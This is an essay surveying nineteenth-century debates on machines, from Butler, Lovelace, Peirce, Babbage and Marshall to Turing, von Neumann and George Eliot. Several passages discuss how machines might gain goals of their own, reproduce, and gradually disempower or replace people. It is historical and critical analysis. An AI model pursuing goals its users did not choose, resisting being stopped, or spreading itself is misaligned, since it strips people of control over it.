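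The main argument holds without them, and it answers Cellarius well. Cellarius pointed to the men who spend their lives feeding boilers, but people also spend much of their lives feeding themselves, and that doesn't make them slaves to their stomachs. He took the impossibility of destroying all machines as proof of bondage, but a man cannot give up his heart either, and it would be odd to call him its slave. Even the speed of mechanical progress, which alarmed Cellarius most, is good news if machines are part of us, because their progress is then ours.

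If possessions are limbs, Butler argues, the real varieties of the human race are the rich and the poor, who differ in physical organisation far more than any two peoples do. A rich man can go from New Zealand to England at will, while "an invisible fatality" keeps the poor man's legs within narrow limits. Butler calls the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. He half withdraws this, and insists that a man worth a thousand horse-power is only more highly organised than his neighbour, not better. But he now recognises that machines add to the power of particular people, a point absent from his 1863 letter.

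### Two theories in one summer

Butler published opposing arguments about machines in July 1865, so he had not simply changed his mind since 1863. On 1 July, a London paper called *The Reasoner* printed "The Mechanical Creation", an enlarged version of his 1863 letter, which argued that machines were a new kingdom of life. Four weeks later, *The Press* in Christchurch printed his case against that view, arguing that machines were human limbs.

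Butler had probably written the reply before the enlarged letter came out. He had been back in London since the previous August, and mail to New Zealand took about two months. The reply also mentions "the late Mr. Cobden", the free-trade politician Richard Cobden, who died on 2 April 1865, so Butler wrote it in April or May. He seems to have been trying out two theories at once, and he sent them to readers in England and New Zealand.

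Butler used both in *Erewhon*, where "The Mechanical Creation" became the professor's treatise. In his 1901 preface he recalled a second article that took "a different point of view" and became the basis of another passage in the novel. Henry Festing Jones, who edited Butler's works, identified the article as "Lucubratio Ebria". Butler added that this view had led him to the theory of his *Life and Habit* (1877), in which inheritance is a kind of unconscious memory. The limb theory therefore stayed in his thinking longer than the theory that made him famous.

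### The Erewhonian who lost, and Ernst Kapp

At the end of the novel's chapters on machines, a second Erewhonian writer answers the professor. He says that animals' limbs are all attached to their bodies, whereas many of ours are detached, some of them hundreds of miles away. When a man digs, he argues, the shaft of the spade is an extra bone and the iron plate is a new kind of hand. He repeats Butler's joke from 1865 that a railway train is a seven-leagued foot that five hundred people can own at once. He also ranks people by horse-power, and thinks that anyone who can make a special train part of himself is, in Butler's words, "more highly organized" than someone who has only legs.

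The second writer loses, and the ban goes ahead. Butler does not explain what was wrong with the reply, and the professor's extracts contain no direct answer to it. One possible reason is that the second writer describes what machines are now, while the professor had already said that he feared no existing machine, only what machines were turning into.

The German geographer Ernst Kapp reached a similar theory, apparently without having read Butler. His *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877), one of the first books with "philosophy of technology" in its title, argues that tools are projections of human organs. The bent finger becomes a hook, the cupped hand a bowl, and the forearm and fist a hammer. Kapp thought that people model tools on their organs without realising it, and only afterwards use the tools to understand the organs. Optical instruments, for instance, helped physiologists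 work out how the eye forms an image. He extended the idea to large systems, comparing telegraph lines to nerves and railways to blood vessels.

Butler treats machines as limbs added to the body and cares about what they do to the person who adds them, whereas Kapp is explaining where the design of a tool comes from. Kapp's explanation works well for hammers but much less well for wheels, since no animal's leg turns on an axle. For the steam engine he relies on a similarity of function, since the engine, like the body, turns fuel into heat and motion. By that standard, almost any machine resembles some part of a person. The similarity is not reassuring either, because a machine modelled on a person's stomach can still be separate from that person, and an engine that burns its own fuel is what had alarmed Butler's professor.

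### Etzler's paradise

Before any of these theories appeared, John Adolphus Etzler, a German-born inventor living in America, published an ambitious plan for putting machines to human use in *The Paradise Within the Reach of All Men* (1833). He promised that within ten years everyone could live in comfort without working. Wind, waves, tides and sunlight would supply the power, and raised water would store it for calm or cloudy days. Etzler wanted a few simple machines to make nearly everything people need, including more machines, instead of an automaton for every trade.

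Taylor (2024), in *An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"*, quotes Etzler's claim that once the first machines and moulds exist, the rest can be multiplied "to any number required, without any labor or expense". Etzler assumed that people would decide what was worth making and machines would do the work, as limbs do for a body, though he never called machines limbs. In his paradise, someone who likes sculpture makes one model of a figure and machines produce as many copies as anybody wants.

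Etzler's financial calculations assumed that the number of machines would grow tenfold every year, doubling about every three and a half months. One machine would become 10 after one year, 100 after two, and 100,000 after five. By the end of the ten years in which he promised paradise, there would be ten billion machines, or roughly nine for every person then alive.

The multiplication is correct, but it leaves out the materials needed to build the machines. If each machine contains a tonne of iron, increasing their number from 100,000 to a million in the sixth year would take 900,000 tonnes, more than all the iron Britain smelted in 1830. Four years later, the machines would contain ten billion tonnes. Growth at a fixed rate has to stop when something runs short, as it does for Wallace's birds, and Taylor notes that Etzler gave little thought to the supply of raw materials. The calculation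 also doesn't account for machines that break or wear out.

A machine that casts copies of itself needs a mould of itself. It is hard to see how that mould could fit inside the machine, because the machine would then also have to contain a mould for the mould. Taylor suggests that a group of machines might reproduce together, each with moulds for different parts and some of them assembling the parts. Butler described a similar kind of collective reproduction four decades later.

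Etzler tried to found his community through the Tropical Emigration Society, which he set up in London with a partner in 1844. The society attracted thousands of paying members and sent more than 200 people to Venezuela, where at least 23 died. Historians disagree about how much he was to blame. Nobody had built a machine that could copy itself, so the disaster is evidence about the management of colonies and has little bearing on the calculation.

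Henry David Thoreau reviewed Etzler's book in "Paradise (To Be) Regained" in November 1843, more than a decade before *Walden*. He was not hostile to machinery. He enjoyed the thought of so much unused wind and sunlight, and agreed that people made poor use of them. But he objected to the plan's aim of comfort and pleasure, because he thought people should reform themselves before they reformed the globe. He was also suspicious of the plan because it could not begin until enough people had bought shares.

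Thoreau joked about Etzler's promise to reduce all labour to a short turn of some crank. He pointed out that somebody still has to turn it, and asked whether a smaller crank could turn the first one. He concluded that it could not, because behind every machine is what he called "the crank within", a person's own energy and will.

The argument is weak as an account of how machines work, because a waterwheel turns without human energy and a governor lets a machine work its own valve. Its point about purposes is harder to dismiss. Even if Etzler's machines did all the work in the world, someone would still have to want the work done. Butler makes a similar point at the end of his 1865 article, when he allows that a man's will may have as much power as all the horse-power it can influence. His example is Cobden, who had changed the country's trade laws although he owned few steam engines.

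### A limb with a will of its own

A hand has no purposes of its own, even though it can pull back from a hot stove before its owner has thought about it. A heart also beats without conscious control, so a part of the body can regulate itself and still be part of the body. By this standard, a steam engine with a governor to keep its speed steady counts as an extension of its owner's body, because the owner still sets the speed.

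The argument that machines are limbs depends on machines having no ends of their own, and Butler gives no reason why they never could. His first examples, an umbrella, a watch, a pocket-book, spectacles and false teeth, have none. But he completes his picture of a well-developed man with "a large box upon wheels, two horses, and a coachman". The horses can bolt and the coachman can give notice. They act like the owner's limbs because he controls the horses with reins and pays the coachman wages, and an owner who forgot this would eventually lose the coachman's service.

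Calling a machine a limb describes how it behaves at present. If it pursued a goal that its user had not chosen, and kept pursuing it when he tried to stop it, the name would no longer apply, however much the machine had once resembled an arm. Trost, the optimist in George Eliot's 1879 essay on machines, makes an argument with the same weakness. The professor has not won the debate, because he never showed how a machine would acquire such a goal, but his opponent cannot rule out the possibility just by defining machines as limbs.

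A second difference between machines and limbs applies even to machines with no will. An arm dies with its owner, and its design reaches the next generation only through his children, so natural selection favours arms that benefit their owners. A machine can outlive its owner, change hands or be used by his enemy, and its design spreads whenever somebody copies it, whether or not the first owner prospered. Calling machines "our" limbs also ignores the question of whose limbs they are. The self-acting mule, for example, benefited the mill owners who bought it but not the spinners they dismissed.

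### What the limbs do to the body

The second Erewhonian's one serious worry about his own theory is that machines make a weak man nearly as capable as a strong one, so people of poor physique no longer fail and can pass their weakness on to their children. He fears, in Butler's words, that "the whole body might become purely rudimentary", leaving a man who is nothing but soul and mechanism.

This fits oddly with his ranking of people by horse-power. He says that machines even out people's powers, but also that they make a millionaire a higher organism than a labourer. Both could be true if wealth replaced muscle as what separates people, but then competition would be as fierce as ever, with only its object changed. Relaxed selection would also take a great many generations to wither an arm, and his talk of "inferior physique" assumes that a body is worth only what it can win in a contest.

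Skill can disappear much faster than bodily strength. Once the mills had discharged their hand-mule spinners and trained nobody to replace them, the skill of winding thread by hand could be lost within one working lifetime. The owners would still give the orders, but fewer people could tell whether a machine was doing the job badly, or do it themselves if the machine stopped. This could lead to gradual disempowerment even if no machine had goals of its own. The limb theory is a fair reply to fears of a takeover by the machines of 1865, but it does not address this loss of skill.

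The Erewhonian finally describes what a person might become with almost no body as "an intelligent but passionless principle of mechanical action". His theory depends on people to supply all the desires, but a person without passions would have very little use for limbs.

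## Whether a machine can think or only obey: Lovelace, Babbage and Alfred Marshall

Butler's claim that machines are limbs assumed that they have no purposes of their own. Ada Lovelace had given a reason to think so in 1843, when she wrote that the most advanced machine yet designed could carry out orders but could not originate anything. If that is true of every machine, machines might do harm on somebody's orders but could not take over on their own. Other sceptics argued that no machine could play chess, choose its own problems or make anything more complex than itself. Charles Babbage thought a machine could play chess, and around 1867 Alfred Marshall described how a machine might learn things nobody had taught it.

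### What Lovelace denied

Lovelace had translated an article on Babbage's Analytical Engine by Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer reporting on lectures Babbage gave in Turin in 1840. She added seven notes, labelled A to G and titled *Notes by the Translator*, which she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage. She begins the last note by warning readers against "exaggerated ideas" of what the engine could do. She writes that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It can do "whatever we know how to ...", but it cannot anticipate mathematical truths, and its purpose is to help people use what they already know.

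Lovelace still thought the engine could do more than arithmetic. In Note A she explains that its punched cards specify the operations separately from the numbers, so the same operations could act on other things whose relations follow suitable rules. If the relations between musical notes could be expressed by such rules, the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music of any degree of complexity".

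The music passage is consistent with Lovelace's famous denial at the other end of the notes. The engine could write a new piece and still originate nothing in her sense, because people would have supplied the rules of harmony. She also expected it to produce new knowledge. Astronomers had published rival values for about 295 numbers describing the Moon's motion. Only 101 of these agreed exactly, and 14 differed even in sign. An engine that made no mistakes could remove the errors that came from the calculation.

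Lovelace's argument depends on what people "know how to order". Somebody can know how to order a calculation without knowing the result. They might also order a machine to change its own procedure in response to what happens to it. Lovelace went part of the way towards this in her program for calculating a sequence called the Bernoulli numbers, which has the engine test whether a result is zero and take one of two courses accordingly. But a person has laid out both courses beforehand, and Lovelace does not consider a machine that works out a new one from experience.

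Lovelace was describing one engine that nobody had built, and she was careful not to claim to know too much about it. She thought that only building and using it could settle, to everyone's satisfaction, whether it could follow mathematics to its full extent. She also admitted that "the cards may give it wrong orders". An obedient machine would carry out those orders exactly, so even if every machine could only obey, as she said of this one, people would still have to notice their own mistakes in time.

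### Peirce and Hall on what machines lack

By the 1880s there were machines that did logic. The English economist William Stanley Jevons had built one with a keyboard by 1870, and Allan Marquand of Princeton later built a better one. The operator entered the premises, and the machine displayed every combination of terms consistent with them. A simple syllogism took ten movements on Jevons's machine and two key presses on Marquand's, but on both machines the operator still had to pick the conclusion out of a list.

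The American philosopher C. S. Peirce, in *Logical Machines* (1887), thought these devices were useful mainly as evidence of how much thinking a machine could do. He considered the principle simple. If a builder connects the parts so that event A forces event B, and B forces event C, then A also forces C, although nobody connected A to C directly. The machine has in effect reasoned "if A then B, if B then C, therefore if A then C". Since the parts of any machine are related in ways that nobody expressly intended, Peirce was willing to call every machine a reasoning machine.

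But he also thought that every machine has "two inherent impotencies". First, it has no initiative: "It cannot find its own problems; it cannot feed itself." Second, it has absolute limits, because it can do only the one thing its maker designed it to do. The logic machines could handle only a few letters, while a mind with a pencil and plenty of paper can keep going indefinitely.

The comparison behind the second weakness is unfair because Peirce gives the mind paper but gives the machine no equivalent. He says himself that an unaided mind is limited too, and a machine with a large enough store of cards or paper would be no more limited than a person with a pencil and paper. Lovelace had already written that the Analytical Engine's design set no limit on the size or number of the quantities it used.

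Peirce has a better case on initiative. His example is a theorem in geometry whose proof starts from a few premises and uses very simple reasoning, but takes 70 or 80 steps. The difficulty is in choosing the steps, because even with only two options at each of 70 steps, there would be about 10²¹ possible routes, far too many to try one by one. Peirce asks how anyone could make a machine that would find the right one. The question was fair in 1887, but he had shown only that the task was hard, not that it was impossible, and programs now find much longer proofs. He also argues that even a machine that found the proof would be doing only the special kind of thing its makers had designed it to do.

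Peirce did not regret that the machine lacked initiative. "We do not want it to do its own business, but ours," he wrote, and he complained that balloons had too much initiative. He compared an original machine to an original professor, whom no American board of college trustees would hire. This is a reason not to build machines with initiative, and it resembles the point that buyers want engines they can stop. But Peirce added that if people keep the initiative for themselves, they also keep "the principal labor". People build machines to save labour, so they have a strong motive to hand over the part of the work that Peirce wanted them to keep.

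Some people were happy to let machines reason because they did not think reasoning was the best part of a person. MIT Technology Review's *Fearsome Machines* (2017) quotes Mary Everest Boole, the widow of the logician George Boole, who thought calculation and reasoning were work "for clever combinations of iron and wood" rather than for human souls.

In 1891 the American author Wilford Hall proposed a different limit on machines while trying to show that life needed a divine creator, even if Darwin was right about how it later evolved. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Hall seems to have accepted that a machine might reproduce, but he thought no inventor would expect one to "evolve other inventions even still more complex than itself".

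Hall appealed to what inventors expect, but no inventor had any experience of self-reproducing machines. His rule is also hard to reconcile with Darwin's theory, which he was prepared to accept. If Darwin was right, simple organisms have had descendants far more complex than themselves, and Hall needed to explain why machines that reproduced with small variations could not.

### Poe's case against a chess-playing machine

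In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a famous chess-playing automaton, the "Turk", was a fraud with a person hidden inside. The Turk was a life-sized figure seated at a cabinet full of machinery. Baron Kempelen had built it in the previous century, and the showman Johann Maelzel was exhibiting it in America.

Poe thought he could prove, without examining the chess-playing Turk, that a mind controlled it. He argued that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so a mechanism can work from the data to the answer. In chess, he reasoned, no move determines the next, and the opponent can always do something unexpected. He concluded that Babbage's calculating machine was possible, but that the Turk's play was "regulated by mind, and by nothing else".

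According to the website History of Information, the contrast is between machines that can use the result of one operation to determine the next and machines that cannot. Babbage's Difference Engine, the machine Poe had in mind, could not do this, but Babbage was already designing the Analytical Engine, which could.

Poe confused two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can predict how a game of chess will go, because nobody knows what the opponent will do. But a player needs only a rule for choosing a move in whatever position he finds on the board, and that rule can be as fixed as the rules of arithmetic.

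Poe's evidence from watching the Turk was much better. In his essay, printed in the *Southern Literary Messenger*, he describes a slight movement under the figure's left shoulder about two seconds before its arm moved. If the opponent took back his move in that interval, the arm stayed still, even when Maelzel had his back to the board. Something in the cabinet was evidently watching the game, and in 1836 only a person could have done that.

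Poe also noted that the Turk sometimes lost, and argued that a true machine "would always win". He reasoned that if a mechanism could win one game, extending the same principle would let it win all of them, and no inventor would have stopped halfway. But a machine that looks two moves ahead may beat a careless player and lose to a good one. Looking further ahead takes more machinery or more time, and an inventor could easily run out of both.

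### Babbage's automaton for games of skill

Some time after Lovelace's notes appeared, Babbage took up games to test his methods on a new kind of problem. He asked people of all ages and classes whether games of skill required human reason, and nearly all said yes. Some argued that if such games did not require reason, an automaton could play them. Babbage concluded that an automaton could play "every game of skill".

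His reasoning deals with Poe's difficulty about the opponent, although he was not answering Poe. Suppose the automaton can find the best move in any position whatever. It makes its move and the opponent replies. The reply produces another position, and the automaton can by assumption deal with that one too. It never has to predict the opponent, so the whole problem comes down to choosing well in a single position. Babbage had the automaton work through a series of questions:

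1. Is the position possible under the rules, and has either side already won?
2. Can the automaton win with its next move? If so, it makes that move.
3. Could the opponent win if it were his turn? If so, the automaton prevents it if it can.
4. Is there a move that could give the automaton two different ways of winning on its following turn?
5. If not, what can it find by looking three or more moves ahead?

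Chess becomes difficult at the last question. Babbage allowed a hundred moves on each side and concluded that the Analytical Engine could represent far more combinations than the game required. He was right that it could represent them, since modern estimates put the number of legal chess positions at about 5 × 10⁴⁴, and a single 50-digit number can take more values than that. But a machine that checked a billion positions every second would need more than 10²⁷ years to examine them all. The chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 looked only some way ahead and estimated which side stood better, a method closer to Babbage's list of questions than to his claim about combinations.

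Babbage chose noughts and crosses, which he called "tit-tat-to", for an actual design, and soon hit an unexpected problem. When two moves were equally good, the machine had no rule for choosing between them and would try to make both. He therefore had it count the games it had won. If the number was even, it would play the first move, and if odd, the second. For three equally good moves, it would divide the number by three and use the remainder to choose.

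Babbage noticed that a spectator might watch a game-playing machine for a long time without discovering the rule behind its moves. Its play would look like free choice or chance, although its designer had fixed every move. Surprising behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a machine has a will.

Babbage hoped to pay for the Analytical Engine by exhibiting a machine that played tic-tac-toe. The players would be two mechanical children, accompanied by a lamb that bleated and a cock that crowed. He gave up after finding that a machine for composing Latin verses and a talking machine had both lost money, while the most profitable show for years had been the performer General Tom Thumb.

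Babbage remained confident about chess-playing machines. American Heritage's *1873 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago* (1998) describes a *Harper's Weekly* article by a writer who had interviewed him before his death in 1871. Babbage had told the writer that machines might discover perfect play at chess, which generations of players had failed to find. The writer wondered whether machines that beat people in one field might do so in others, and whether *Erewhon* was so far wrong to predict that machines would employ "mannery" instead of being employed by men. But a machine that played perfect chess would still play only when somebody set up the board, and Babbage had said nothing about machines that choose what to do.

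### How Marshall's machine learns

In the 1860s Marshall, the future economist, was a young Cambridge mathematician interested in philosophy. He wanted to know how much of the mind he could explain mechanically. In "Ye Machine" he designed an imaginary machine with sensors, moving parts and an inner mechanism that would let it learn. His sources included Babbage's engines and the psychologist Alexander Bain's theory that the mind works by associating ideas.

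*Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes the essential passage. The machine contains an indefinite number of wheels of various sizes, and it learns in four steps:

1. Two wheels happen to turn at the same time.
2. The machine connects them with a light, loose band.
3. When one wheel later turns alone, the band pulls on the other, but it slips if something resists.
4. Each time the two wheels turn together again, the band tightens, until one wheel can drive the other.

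An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a habit. Suppose a stoker rings a bell whenever he brings the machine coal, and the coal pushes open the machine's fuel door as it arrives. The sound of the bell turns one wheel, and the movement of the door turns another. The band starts with a grip of 1 unit and gains 1 unit each time both wheels turn. The band needs a grip of 4 units to move the door.

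| Coal deliveries so far | Grip of the band | What happens if the bell rings without coal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The band slips and the door stays shut |
| 2 | 2 | The band slips and the door stays shut |
| 3 | 3 | The band slips and the door stays shut |
| 4 | 4 | The bell wheel turns the door wheel and the door opens |

After four deliveries, the machine opens its door when the bell rings, though nobody built it to do this or told it what the bell meant. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at signals of food in much the same way some thirty years later. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together.

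The machine would learn poorly if its bands could only tighten. If a boy now rings the bell for fun, the door opens, no coal arrives and cold air gets into the furnace. But both wheels have turned together, so the band tightens to 5 and the mistake strengthens the habit. Marshall also described how the machine could learn from the good or bad results of its actions. In the same illustration, a bad result could loosen the band by 2 units. After one false ring the grip would fall from 4 to 2, and the door would stay shut the next time the boy rang the bell.

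Marshall called this first mechanism the machine's Cerebellum and added a second, the Cerebrum, which could reason about sequences of future events by what *Babbage Meets Darwin* calls "internal meditation". A machine with only a Cerebellum has to open the door to find out what follows, but one that also had a Cerebrum could work through the sequence of bell, open door and cold air beforehand, and leave the door shut. Marshall thought such a machine could go on to learn language, arithmetic, geometry and natural science.

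Marshall's machine would be very hard to build. A thousand wheels make 499,500 pairs, each of which might need a band, and Marshall leaves the most difficult job to "the Machine itself", which has to detect that two wheels have moved together and fit a band between them. He meant it as a thought experiment, and it shows that learning from experience can be broken down into small mechanical steps, none of which requires a mind.

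Lovelace had left out this possibility. A designer orders the machine to tighten and loosen its bands, and in that sense it only obeys. But the designer gives no orders about bells or doors, and two identical machines with different stokers would come to behave differently. Predicting what a particular machine would do would require studying its history as well as its plans. Knowing that a machine obeys its design is therefore much less reassuring if it is designed to learn.

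### Offspring that dig for their own coal

Marshall next supposed that the machine, "like Paley's watch, might make others like itself". Paley, a clergyman, had imagined such a watch. Accidents would make the descendants vary slightly. Those best suited to their surroundings would get fuel most easily and stay active longest, so natural selection would be "in full operation". He thought this selection might eventually give machines the ability to cooperate and communicate, and even sympathy and moral character.

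In Butler's writings, machines spread when people find them useful, so his professor had trouble explaining why they would acquire purposes that conflict with human ones. Marshall's machines spread by finding fuel and copying themselves, whether or not people find them useful. Over many generations, this kind of selection would favour machines that behaved as if they wanted fuel, and they could come into conflict with people who wanted the same coal.

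Marshall therefore explained better than Butler how machines could come to have goals of their own, but he assumed the hardest part, self-reproduction. He borrowed the idea from Paley and did not say how a machine of wheels and bands would build another. He does not seem to have been worried by the prospect. He imagined that a very powerful machine with an enormous number of associations might find laws that people had not yet discovered and "set to work to dig for its own coal" in places where nobody knew of any.

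Twenty years later Peirce wrote that a machine "cannot feed itself". He could not have known that Marshall had imagined one that did, because Marshall's paper was not published until 1994. Only a small Cambridge club had heard it. Its members included the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the logician John Venn.

Marshall thought that mechanism could account for everything animals do, but that explaining the human mind required self-consciousness as well. His machine is a model of intelligent behaviour, and he did not claim that it would be aware of anything.

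### Machines that mend their own defects

An American religious magazine, the *Primitive Expounder*, had already raised the possibility of machines that improve themselves. In 1847 it reprinted a story from the editor of the *Common School Advocate*, who had come across a man demonstrating a crank-operated calculator on his way to Cincinnati. The man said it would do away with the labour of thinking. It could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and he said it was just as good at fractions and higher mathematics. The editor feared that such machines would do terrible harm in schools.

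The *Expounder* then asked whether such machines, once further improved, might think of a plan to "remedy all their own defects" and go on to "grind out ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind!" The question was half a joke, in a piece that makes fun of a salesman and opens by announcing that machinery can now do people's thinking for them. The piece doesn't explain how this would happen, and an adding machine has no way of discovering its own defects. But the joke describes a machine that first corrects itself and then surpasses people, which is a simple form of what researchers now call recursive self-improvement.

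Peirce later made the ability to correct defects his test of real reasoning. In *Reasoning and Instinct*, an undated manuscript probably from around 1900, he wrote that only the expense kept anyone from building a machine that would produce all the known theorems of arithmetic and advance the subject faster than people were. He thought it would be wasteful to deny that such a machine reasons merely because it is not conscious. But he would not strictly call it a reasoning machine unless, "were there any defect in it, it would improve itself in that respect".

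He explained this by comparing reasoning with following a rule of thumb. Someone who applies a rule without understanding it goes hopelessly wrong when the rule does not fit the case, while someone who reasons is always ready to re-examine the method and then to criticise that re-examination. If a machine cannot do this, its users must check it themselves before trusting its conclusions.

Marshall's machine passes a small part of this test, because a bad result changes what it does next, but it does not examine the rule by which it tightens and loosens its bands. Peirce concedes that human self-criticism is never complete either, since the last act of criticism always goes uncriticised, so the difference between such a machine and a person could be one of degree. He no longer assumes that every machine must lack initiative. He describes what a machine would have to do to pass the test, and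 somebody could try to build one that does it.

### Turing's reply to Lovelace

The mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described what was known about one engine and had not ruled out a machine that could think for itself. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a general-purpose computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer. If any such computer could learn, the Analytical Engine could too. He wrote that Lovelace and Babbage had been under no obligation to claim everything that could be claimed for it.

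He then considered another version of the objection, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He said machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He blamed the objection on the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. This is a good answer to people who think a machine that follows orders can't produce unexpected results, but Lovelace had never thought so. She had described using the engine to get results that people "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining".

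At the end of his paper, Turing came closer to what Lovelace had actually denied. He suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. He warned that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine. Such a machine could acquire methods that nobody had ordered it to use. The proposal resembles Marshall's, which Turing could not have read.

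Turing's reply makes Lovelace's limit on machines less plausible, and so removes some of the comfort that people might take from her remark. It does not settle whether a machine could have purposes of its own, since the teacher decides what to reward. But a teacher who cannot see what the machine has learned cannot be certain that it has learned what the rewards were meant to teach.

### Von Neumann's reply on complexity

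The mathematician John von Neumann took up Hall's question in lectures from 1948 onwards, though he was not replying to Hall. He recognised why people expect machines to make only things simpler than themselves. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete plan of the product as well as the tools for making it, so it ought to be the more complicated of the two. To show that this is wrong, he described a machine with three parts and a written description for it to work from:

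1. A constructor reads the description and builds whatever it specifies.
2. A copier duplicates the description without acting on it.
3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and attaches the new description to the new machine.

If the description is of these three parts themselves, the machine builds another like itself, including the description, and the new machine can do the same. This also solves the problem with Etzler's moulds, because the copier duplicates the description, so the description does not have to contain a description of itself.

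Now suppose the description specifies the three parts and an extra device, such as a drill. The parent has no drill, but its offspring has one, along with a description that will give a drill to its own offspring, so the machine has made something more complex than itself. A chance error in the description would also pass to later generations, which supplies the inherited variation that natural selection needs.

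Von Neumann refuted the general rule that a machine's products must be simpler than the machine, but he did not explain where good descriptions come from. In the example, somebody had to add the drill. Most chance errors would produce a machine that did not work, so finding the few improvements would take a long process of selection. His machine also drew on an unlimited stock of ready-made parts, and he set aside the question of where its energy came from, whereas Marshall's machine had to find its own fuel.

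## George Eliot on unconscious machines replacing people

In 1879 the novelist George Eliot (the pen name of Mary Ann Evans) imagined a machine that could find its own materials and reproduce, as Alfred Marshall had in the 1860s. Unlike Marshall, she had a character argue that such machines would replace humanity and would feel nothing.

Eliot makes the argument in *Shadows of the Coming Race*, the second-to-last chapter of her final book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, a set of essays by an imaginary scholar named Theophrastus. In this essay he argues with his friend Trost, an optimist who expects the world to become the best one possible and whose name is German for "consolation". According to Small's study of the essay, *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Eliot's partner, the philosopher George Henry Lewes, sent the manuscript to her publisher nine days before he died in November 1878.

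### From weighing coins to finding premises

Theophrastus starts at the Bank of England, where a machine weighs gold sovereigns. It lifts each coin, balances it for an instant, and sends it one way if heavy enough and the other if too light. He calls it a "little steel Rhadamanthus", after a judge of the dead in Greek myth.

The machine was real, and Small traces it to an invention by William Cotton, a governor of the Bank, that was in development from 1842. From 1866 an improved version by the engineers Napier & Son checked all the gold and silver coins that passed through the Bank. A new sovereign weighed just under 8 grams and stopped being legal tender once it had lost about a twentieth of a gram. The automaton could detect that loss faster and more consistently than a clerk with hand scales, but it applied a limit that Parliament had chosen.

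Theophrastus moves on to instruments that measure tiny distances and traces of heat, needles that record how quickly a person reacts, and a machine "for drawing the right conclusion". According to *George Eliot among the Machines* (2024), Eliot had Jevons's keyboard logic machine in mind. She had also visited laboratories where machines recorded people's bodily processes and, the machines' users believed, the flow of thoughts and emotions.

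Theophrastus then predicts that inventors will "doubtless" turn the logic machine into "an automaton for finding true premises". This is a much bigger step than he admits. The operator of Jevons's machine had to supply the premises, and if he entered that all metals float, the machine would derive valid conclusions from that false premise. More keys or faster levers would not have enabled it to find true premises, because that requires finding out about the world.

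His own list contains part of an answer, though he doesn't make the connection. One of the instruments, the thermopile, turns heat into an electric current, so it measures something about the world. In principle, somebody could wire it to a logic machine to supply a true premise, such as that one end of a bar is warmer than the other, though a person would still have to decide that the bar was worth measuring.

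### Trost's case for human control

Trost replies that machines are the slaves of the human race and depend on it so fully that "When we cease, they cease." They need our "tendance and regulation", and people have to interpret the reports they produce. He also calls them limbs and finger-tips, as Butler's theory did in 1865. He argues that people are becoming more necessary, because each new machine takes new skill to build and often a sharper observer to read.

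Every machine in 1879 depended on people to keep it working. If everyone at the Bank of England had left for good, its coin-weighing automaton would have weighed the coins already in front of it, then sat idle and rusted.

Theophrastus answers with Trost's own earlier claim that machines need less and less tending as they improve. He asks how Trost can be sure that they will never supply, repair and reproduce themselves. The question is fair, but a need that keeps shrinking may never reach zero, and how much tending a machine needs is weak evidence of who controls it. Trost later imagines someone clearing all of London's refuse by pressing a brass button now and then. That person does almost no work but can still decide not to press the button. People could lose that choice through dependence or lost skill long before any machine fed or repaired itself.

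Trost's other argument is about what people will do with their free time. He wants humanity to act as a "nervous centre" for the machines, and he thinks delicate instruments create more work for the mind than many generations could finish. The telescope is evidence for this, since it gave astronomers far more to think about. But he assumes that people will remain better than machines at thinking about the results, which is the point in dispute. He also promises the former scavengers "exquisite enjoyment" of science but doesn't say who will provide for them.

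Small, who reads the essay as a parody, thinks neither speaker reasons well. Theophrastus's argument is weakest when he compares himself to a thoughtful carp. He says energetic people like Trost find it hard to imagine their own deaths, so a duller creature can see the end of humanity more clearly. This might explain why Trost is confident, but it doesn't show that he is wrong, and a gloomy man may find extinction easy to imagine for equally bad reasons.

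### How people dwindle

Theophrastus thinks most of the damage would come before any machine could reproduce. He expects the decline to go roughly like this:

1. Machines take over the humbler kinds of work, including work done by people who are not suited to anything else.
2. With less call for their energies, people become fewer. Nearly all of those who remain grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" and have few, sickly children.
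3. Machines that repair and reproduce themselves appear, while a few inventors, calculators and thinkers are still in good condition.
4. These last people exhaust their nerves trying to follow what the machines are doing, and fade "like the flame of a candle in the sunlight".

In this account, people gradually lose power without any conflict, and machines replace them only at the end, when hardly anyone is left to notice.

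Eliot's examples fit this order badly, since they suggest that machines might have replaced clerks before scavengers. The Bank's automaton had taken over a job that required close attention, and Jevons's machine did a kind of reasoning, while men still cleared London's refuse by hand.

The fall in population depends on who owns the machines, which Theophrastus never discusses. If the owners kept everything the machines produced, people without wages could not buy food, and their numbers might well fall. But people could stop working without their numbers falling if the owners shared what the machines produced.

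Theophrastus also assumes too quickly that human bodies would decay. A man who does nothing all day grows weak, but his children do not inherit his weakness and can stay strong by exercising. The second Erewhonian's explanation, that machines would let weak people survive and have children, is better, but the process would take a very long time, and the thousand years Theophrastus talks of looking ahead is only about forty generations.

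### Why natural selection need not remove people

Theophrastus challenges Trost to show why a machine could not eventually find its own materials and reproduce by splitting or budding. He adds that such a machine might even arise by accident, since every new device has effects its inventor did not foresee. Once it exists, he says, natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field".

Small considers this bad logic, because the narrator jumps from processes that nobody can know about to an emphatic statement of their consequences. If Trost cannot prove that self-reproducing machines are impossible, it follows only that they remain possible. Even if they came to exist, selection would remove people only if the machines needed the same scarce things as people and were better at getting them, and if people could not stop them.

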